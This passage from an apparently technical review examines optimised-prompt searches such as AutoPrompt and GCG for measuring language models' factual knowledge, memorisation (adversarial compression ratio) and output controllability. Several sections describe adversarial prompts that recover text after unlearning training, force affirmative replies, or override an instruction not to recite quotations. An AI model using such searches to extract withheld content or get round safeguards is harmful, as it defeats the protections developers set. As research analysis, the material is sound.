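When Kervadec and colleagues ran AutoPrompt on three copies of OPT-1.3B with random weights, the resulting prompts had 0% accuracy in nearly every case. Optimised prompts therefore depend on something the model acquires in training, though this could still be an accidental by-product. The researchers doubt that it is pure luck, because some of the same neurons respond to optimised prompts across many tasks. They suggest that the transformer design and overlapping web data may give different models similar responses to unnatural text.

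Distinct activations are not enough to tell which of the two readings is correct. Computer code, lists of keywords and badly misspelled messages would probably also produce different activations from ordinary sentences, even though the model learned to process them from its training data. It would be better to compare optimised prompts with natural text that is equally unusual.

Transfer between models and the choice of tokens are more informative, and both suggest that at least part of the effect comes from regularities that models share. A quirk of one model would not explain why strings optimised on it help GPT-4o answer questions, or why a search for an input that produces a Wikipedia sentence inserts "wiki". The sensitivity to single tokens suggests that the rest of the effect is more specific to the model. Related words may set the topic in a way that many models respond to, while the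 other tokens adjust one model's probabilities until it produces the exact wording.

One could test this by keeping the recognisable words in place, replacing everything else with random tokens, and running the result on both the original model and others. If the discarded tokens had mattered only in the original model, their effect depended on that model's peculiarities. Duan and colleagues came close to this test when they kept the most influential 70% of a natural text's tokens and inserted random ones among them. Accuracy on the maths problems was 16% to 28%, compared with 41% to 75% for the optimised strings. But the shortened texts had lost essential facts. In the published example, a problem about starfish no longer included the number of arms on one animal, so no reader could have solved it.

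## Measuring what a model knows, has memorised or can be made to say

Researchers have also used prompt searches to estimate how many facts a model has learned, whether it has memorised a particular text, and which words a short prompt can make it produce. Each answer depends on whether a suitable prompt exists. Nobody can try every prompt, so the measurement depends on the optimiser as well as the model.

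### Drawing facts out of BERT

LAMA, a benchmark from 2019, tests a model's factual knowledge with fill-in-the-blank sentences. Its main set of encyclopedic facts covers 41 relations, such as place of birth, with up to 1,000 facts for each. Every relation has one hand-written template, which produces sentences such as "Dante was born in ___", and an answer counts as correct if the model ranks the right word first. With these templates, BERT answers 31.1% of the facts correctly.

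A model may give a wrong answer because of how the template is worded. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) give the example of a model that can't fill in Obama's profession in one sentence but might succeed with "Obama worked as a". They argue that any single template gives only a lower bound on what a model knows. They collected and paraphrased more templates, combined the answers, and raised accuracy to 39.6%.

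Shin and colleagues tried to raise this bound further with AutoPrompt. For each relation, they gathered up to 1,000 facts that were not in LAMA and searched for five or seven tokens that, placed between the subject and the blank, made the correct answers more probable. They excluded proper nouns and the answers in the training facts from these tokens so that the search couldn't simply insert a common answer. AutoPrompt reached 43.3% on LAMA, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier method that used one prompt per relation. Shin and colleagues concluded that BERT contains more factual knowledge than previously estimated.

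### A control with no knowledge in it

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, asked whether the optimised prompts themselves supplied some of the answers. The search uses hundreds of facts about each relation, and those facts follow patterns. In LAMA, 60% of the people in the native-language relation speak French, so a prompt that makes the model answer "French" for every name would score 60% without drawing on any knowledge of those people. Names also contain clues, such as "Chevrolet" in "Chevrolet Impala". A simple classifier that learned only from the training facts, with no language model, answered 24.6% of LAMA correctly.

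To test whether a prompt search can exploit such patterns, the researchers ran it on a copy of BERT with random weights. This copy has never learned from text, so any correct answers must come from the facts that guided the search. AutoPrompt scored 0%. OptiPrompt, the researchers' own method, which optimises continuous vectors instead of tokens, scored 19.9%, mostly by making the random network give the most common answer. On the trained model, OptiPrompt scored 50.8%.

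A random network may be too hard to steer with real tokens, so the score of 0% doesn't rule out that AutoPrompt's prompts can supply answers a model doesn't know. When Zhong and colleagues randomised only the embeddings and kept the trained layers, AutoPrompt found prompts that produced the most common answer for some relations, and it got 57.5% of the continents right this way. Kervadec and colleagues' similar result for random copies of OPT-1.3B has the same limitation.

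AutoPrompt's prompts for six relations made the trained BERT give the most common answer more than 95% of the time. Shin and colleagues had presented one of these relations, the position an athlete plays, as a success, since the prompt contained sporting words and accuracy was far higher than with the hand-written template. In the later analysis, accuracy on this relation rose from 0.5% to 41.7%, which is also the share of athletes in the test who are midfielders. BERT was right about all 397 midfielders and wrong about all 555 other athletes. The word "midfielder" was banned from the prompt, but the search still found other words that made BERT produce it.

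Zhong and colleagues then divided LAMA into easy and hard facts. They counted a fact as easy if the simple classifier could predict it, or if either of two partly or fully randomised copies of BERT, trained on the same facts, could do so.

| Facts | Hand-written prompts | Collected and paraphrased | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 41.5% | 47.0% | 68.2% | 75.6% |
| Hard | 24.3% | 25.6% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
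| All | 31.1% | 34.1% | 42.2% | 48.6% |

AutoPrompt improved on the hand-written templates by 26.7 percentage points on the easy facts and by only 2.4 on the hard ones. When the two groups are weighted by size, about five sixths of its improvement comes from facts that were predictable from the training data.

This is only a rough guide to how much extra knowledge AutoPrompt revealed. BERT may really know many of the easy facts, since even the hand-written templates got 41.5% of them right. Some hard facts may follow patterns that the three comparison models missed. Still, OptiPrompt's larger gain on the hard facts suggests that better prompts can draw out more of what a model has learned.

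AutoPrompt can also underestimate what a model knows. For the relation "capital of", the hand-written template scored 73.8% and AutoPrompt 56.2%. The template puts four ordinary words between the subject and the blank, and AutoPrompt had five tokens to work with, so the search probably missed a better prompt that it could have found. Because an optimised prompt can overestimate or underestimate a model's knowledge, its accuracy is not a reliable lower or upper bound on that knowledge.

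*What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) used a benchmark with several phrasings for each fact and found that using many prompts can reveal more facts than using only the best one. But counting a fact as known when any prompt produces it also lets in more lucky guesses. If one prompt always produces "French" and another always produces "English", the model will seem to know the native language of every French and English speaker.

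*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes between encoding a fact and knowing it, which the earlier studies treated as the same thing. A model encodes a fact if at least one context makes the model reproce it, such as the source text cut off just before a name the model has to supply. It knows the fact only if it answers correctly however someone phrases the question. A successful optimised prompt could at most show that a model encodes a fact, because the model may still fail when a person asks in plain English.

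### Memorisation as compression

To test whether a model has memorised a text, researchers often supply the beginning and check whether the model continues it exactly. A developer can defeat this test by instructing the model not to recite the text, which leaves the weights unchanged. Counting a text as memorised whenever any prompt produces it would be too lenient, because the prompt could contain the whole text and a request to repeat it.

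Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, avoid both problems by limiting the length of the prompt. If $M(x)$ is what the model $M$ writes after prompt $x$ when it always chooses its most probable next token, the adversarial compression ratio (ACR) of a text $y$ is

$$\text{ACR}(M, y) = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|}, \qquad x^* = \text{the shortest } x \text{ for which } M(x) = y,$$

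where $|y|$ and $|x^*|$ are lengths in tokens. They call a text from the training data memorised if the ratio is above 1. If the shortest prompt for a 40-token text has 8 tokens, the ratio is 5.

Their program, MiniPrompt, looks for the shortest prompt by running GCG repeatedly at different lengths. It starts with five random tokens and allows GCG up to 200 steps. If GCG fails, the program tries again with five more tokens and 20% more steps. If GCG succeeds, it tries one token fewer. For the 40-token text, the search might go as follows:

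| Prompt length | Result of GCG | Next length |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | fails | 10 |
| 10 | succeeds | 9 |
| 9 | succeeds | 8 |
| 8 | succeeds | 7 |
| 7 | fails | stop and return the 8-token prompt |

Once the program has found a working prompt, a single failure at a shorter length ends the search. If GCG had by chance failed at 8 tokens, the program would have returned the 9-token prompt and a ratio of 4.4. A search takes between a few minutes and about ten hours per text.

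### Quotations, random strings and news

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the definition mainly on Pythia models, whose training data is public. For 100 famous quotations, Pythia-1.4B had an average ratio of 1.17, and 47% of the quotations counted as memorised. Larger Pythia models memorised more of them. The program never found a prompt shorter than its target for 100 strings of random tokens, or for sentences from news articles published after the models were trained.

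The random strings were almost certain to pass, whatever the models had memorised. Each prompt produces only one output, so there can't be more texts with a shorter prompt than there are shorter prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 50,000 times as many strings of a given length as there are shorter prompts, so at most about one random string in 50,000 can have a ratio above 1.

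The same argument is much weaker for ordinary text. At a cross-entropy of 3.7 per token, there are roughly $e^{40 \times 3.7}$, or $10^{64}$, ordinary texts of 40 tokens, and about $10^{66}$ possible prompts of 14 tokens. There are therefore enough prompts for every such text to have its own, which would give a ratio of nearly 3 with no memorisation. Real models don't assign prompts to texts so neatly, but a threshold of 1 has no theoretical guarantee. The test on recent news is much more informative than the one on random strings.

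A result in the paper's appendix also casts doubt on the threshold. When ChatGPT paraphrased the 100 quotations, the average ratio fell to 0.68, which supports the claim that the measure responds to exact wording. But 11% of the paraphrases still had a ratio above 1. The Pythia models' training data predates ChatGPT, so the models can't have memorised its paraphrases, although some paraphrases may have kept long stretches of the original wording.

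One of the Wikipedia sentences that counted as memorised describes a historic apartment building in Indianapolis. Wikipedia has many nearly identical sentences about other buildings, so the model may have learned the pattern and taken the building's name from the prompt, rather than memorised the sentence. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that a short request to count to 1,000 gives a very high ratio. They consider such texts outside the definition's purpose, which is to help settle disputes about creative works.

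*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) reported ratios above 1 for text outside the training data as well as for training text. The researchers first had to change the released code, so the result doesn't contradict the original runs, but it shows that a ratio above 1 is possible without memorisation. Two of the published prompts are 22 and 14 tokens long. The target of the 22-token prompt is longer than any of the random strings in the original test, since those strings had at most 17 tokens. The optimised prompts often contained words from the target. A prompt that supplies the unusual words and leaves the model to fill in the predictable ones can be shorter than the text even if the model hasn't memorised it.

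A stricter threshold would reduce this problem. Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest comparing the ratio with what an ordinary compression program achieves on the same text, and far fewer texts count as memorised under this test. They also suggest using a language model that has certainly never seen the text as the comparison. This would account better for predictable wording, which a language model can exploit more fully than a general compression program.

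The measure also depends on limiting prompts to real tokens. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) optimised continuous vectors instead, and Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, or 448 tokens per vector. The amount a model could reproduce followed much the same trend for different kinds of text. A ratio computed with such vectors would measure how much information they can hold and have little to do with what the model had memorised.

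### Models trained to forget

The ratio is more useful for checking whether a model has really forgotten something. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small open model, on 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, whom it couldn't have learned about anywhere else. They then trained it to forget 5% of the questions and answers. After 16 steps of this training, the model could no longer complete any of those answers exactly, but a considerable share still had a ratio above 1.

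They also examined a Llama 2 chat model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Nearly as much Harry Potter text was compressible after that training as before. In a separate test, they searched for prompts that would make the model begin its reply in the affirmative, without using the right answer in the search. With these prompts, the original model gave 57% of the correct responses and the model trained to forget gave 50%. This test is stronger evidence than a compression ratio, because a search that never uses the answer can't put it into the prompt.

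An instruction not to give famous quotations had even less effect on what Llama-2-7B-Chat could reproduce. The paper reports that five quotations had an average compression ratio of 6.54 with the instruction and 4.74 without it, but it also says that the instruction made compression slightly harder, so it may have swapped the two figures. These ratios are not comparable with those for Pythia, because the prompts included a fixed request for a famous quotation and, in the published example, only the optimised tokens count towards the prompt's length.

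### Which tokens a short prompt can reach

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, borrow their terms from control theory, the study of how an input can steer a system to a desired state. The system is a language model with some fixed text $x_0$, and the input is a prompt that goes before this text. An output is reachable if some prompt makes the model produce it. If $R^k(x_0)$ is the set of outputs reachable with at most $k$ prompt tokens, the model is $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable on a collection of texts and target outputs when

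$$\Pr\{y \notin R^k(x_0)\} \le \epsilon.$$

For example, if prompts of up to 10 tokens can produce the target in 97% of cases, the model is controllable with $k = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.03$.

The experiments considered only outputs of one token, which had to become the model's most probable next token. The researchers first searched for prompts of one to three tokens with a greedy method that adds one token at a time. If it failed, they ran GCG with prompts of 4, 6, 8 and finally 10 tokens. They took the fixed texts from Wikipedia and tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b.

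| Target token | Models | Reached with at most 10 prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The word that actually came next | all three | over 97% |
| One of the model's 75 most probable tokens | all three | at least 85% |
| A token drawn evenly from the whole probability ranking | Falcon-7b | 46.4% |

The first row covers 5,000 texts of 8 to 32 tokens. Its high rate is the least surprising, because the model often considers the word that came next likely. Targeting each of the 75 most probable tokens is a harder test, but the researchers used only 25 texts for it, so the 1,875 targets are far from independent.

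The last row has the lowest rate. Surprisingly, among the tokens that the search reached, the required prompt length had almost no relationship to how probable the token was at first. Prompts of four tokens or fewer were enough to turn some of the least probable tokens into the most probable one. A low initial probability therefore doesn't guarantee that a model won't produce a word. The definition allows the prompt to contain the target itself, so some of these successes may come from the model repeating a word.

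These rates don't apply to whole sentences, since Cherepanova and Zou's success rates fell steeply as their targets got longer. Bhargava and colleagues leave longer outputs to future work. They also caution against comparing model families, because models with different vocabularies have different sets of possible 10-token prompts.

By contrast, *GenCtrl* (2026) finds that language models and image generators are rarely controllable, even on simple tasks. The two results can both be right, because *GenCtrl* studies dialogues and tests which outputs can be reached from every starting point. An output that can be reached from 97% of them would fail.

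### A theorem about attention

Bhargava and colleagues also prove that some outputs are unreachable, but only for a single attention layer. At each position, attention produces a weighted average of vectors computed from the prompt and from the fixed text. A prompt with few tokens can change this average by only a limited amount.

Take the output that the fixed text would produce by itself at position $i$, and let $d_i$ be the size of the part that doesn't point along the desired output. To reach the desired output, the prompt has to cancel this part. The theorem shows that no prompt of $k$ tokens can do so if

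$$d_i > k\gamma_i, \qquad \gamma_i = \frac{e^{\alpha}}{g_i}\,\sigma_v M_u.$$

Here $M_u$ is the largest allowed size of a prompt vector, and $\sigma_v$ is the most that the layer can stretch such a vector when computing its contribution. The factor $e^{\alpha}$ limits how much weight attention can give to a prompt token, and $g_i$ is the total weight on the fixed text before rescaling. If $d_i$ is 2 and $\gamma_i$ is 0.3, six prompt tokens can't be enough, because $6 \times 0.3 = 1.8$, which is less than 2. With seven, the limit is 2.1 and the theorem no longer rules out the output, though a suitable prompt may still not exist.

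*When control meets large language models* (2026) describes the prompts found by searches as a lower bound on the reachable set and the theorem as an upper bound for attention. However, the experiments measure which tokens a complete model can produce, while the theorem restricts the output vectors of one attention layer. A complete model also has feedforward blocks, a residual stream and many more layers, so the theorem can't show how many of the tokens that the search failed to reach in Falcon-7b are actually unreachable.

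### What a weak optimiser does to the numbers

A weak optimiser makes both the compression ratio and the reachable share too low. If $\hat{x}$ is the shortest working prompt that a search finds, the true shortest prompt can't be longer, so

$$\frac{|y|}{|\hat{x}|} \le \frac{|y|}{|x^*|} = \text{ACR}(M, y).$$

Similarly, a search may miss some reachable tokens. If it reaches 46% of a set of targets, at least 46% of that set is reachable.

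To check whether their conclusions depended on GCG, Schwarzschild and colleagues replaced it with a random search that uses no gradients. The prompts it found were slightly longer, but the differences between famous quotations, Wikipedia, news and random strings remained. This makes it less likely that the differences arose because GCG's gradients are more informative for some kinds of text. The comparison doesn't show how close either search came to the shortest possible prompts.

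GCG can underestimate the ratio but not overestimate it, so a ratio of 5 proves that a short prompt exists, while a ratio of 0.8 may mean only that GCG failed to find one. This matters when a developer wants the ratio to be low. *Obliviate* (2025), for instance, used the ratio to test its own method for removing memorised text, on the opening sentences of *Harry Potter*. If the shortest prompt GCG finds for a 40-token text grows from 8 tokens to 20 after such a procedure, the ratio falls from 5 to 2. The procedure may have removed part of the memorised text, or it may have made the short prompt harder for GCG to find.

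Comparisons between models have the same problem. Suppose short prompts can reach 90% of the targets in one model and 70% in another, but the search succeeds on 60% of the reachable targets in the first and 90% in the second. The measured shares would be 54% and 63%. Both are valid lower bounds, but the less controllable model would appear more controllable.

A lower bound on the ratio is also not a lower bound on memorisation. Better optimisers will find shorter prompts for texts the model has never seen as well as for texts it has memorised, so more of both will pass a fixed threshold of 1. Researchers who use a stronger search should therefore also run it on text from outside the training data and set the threshold from those results.
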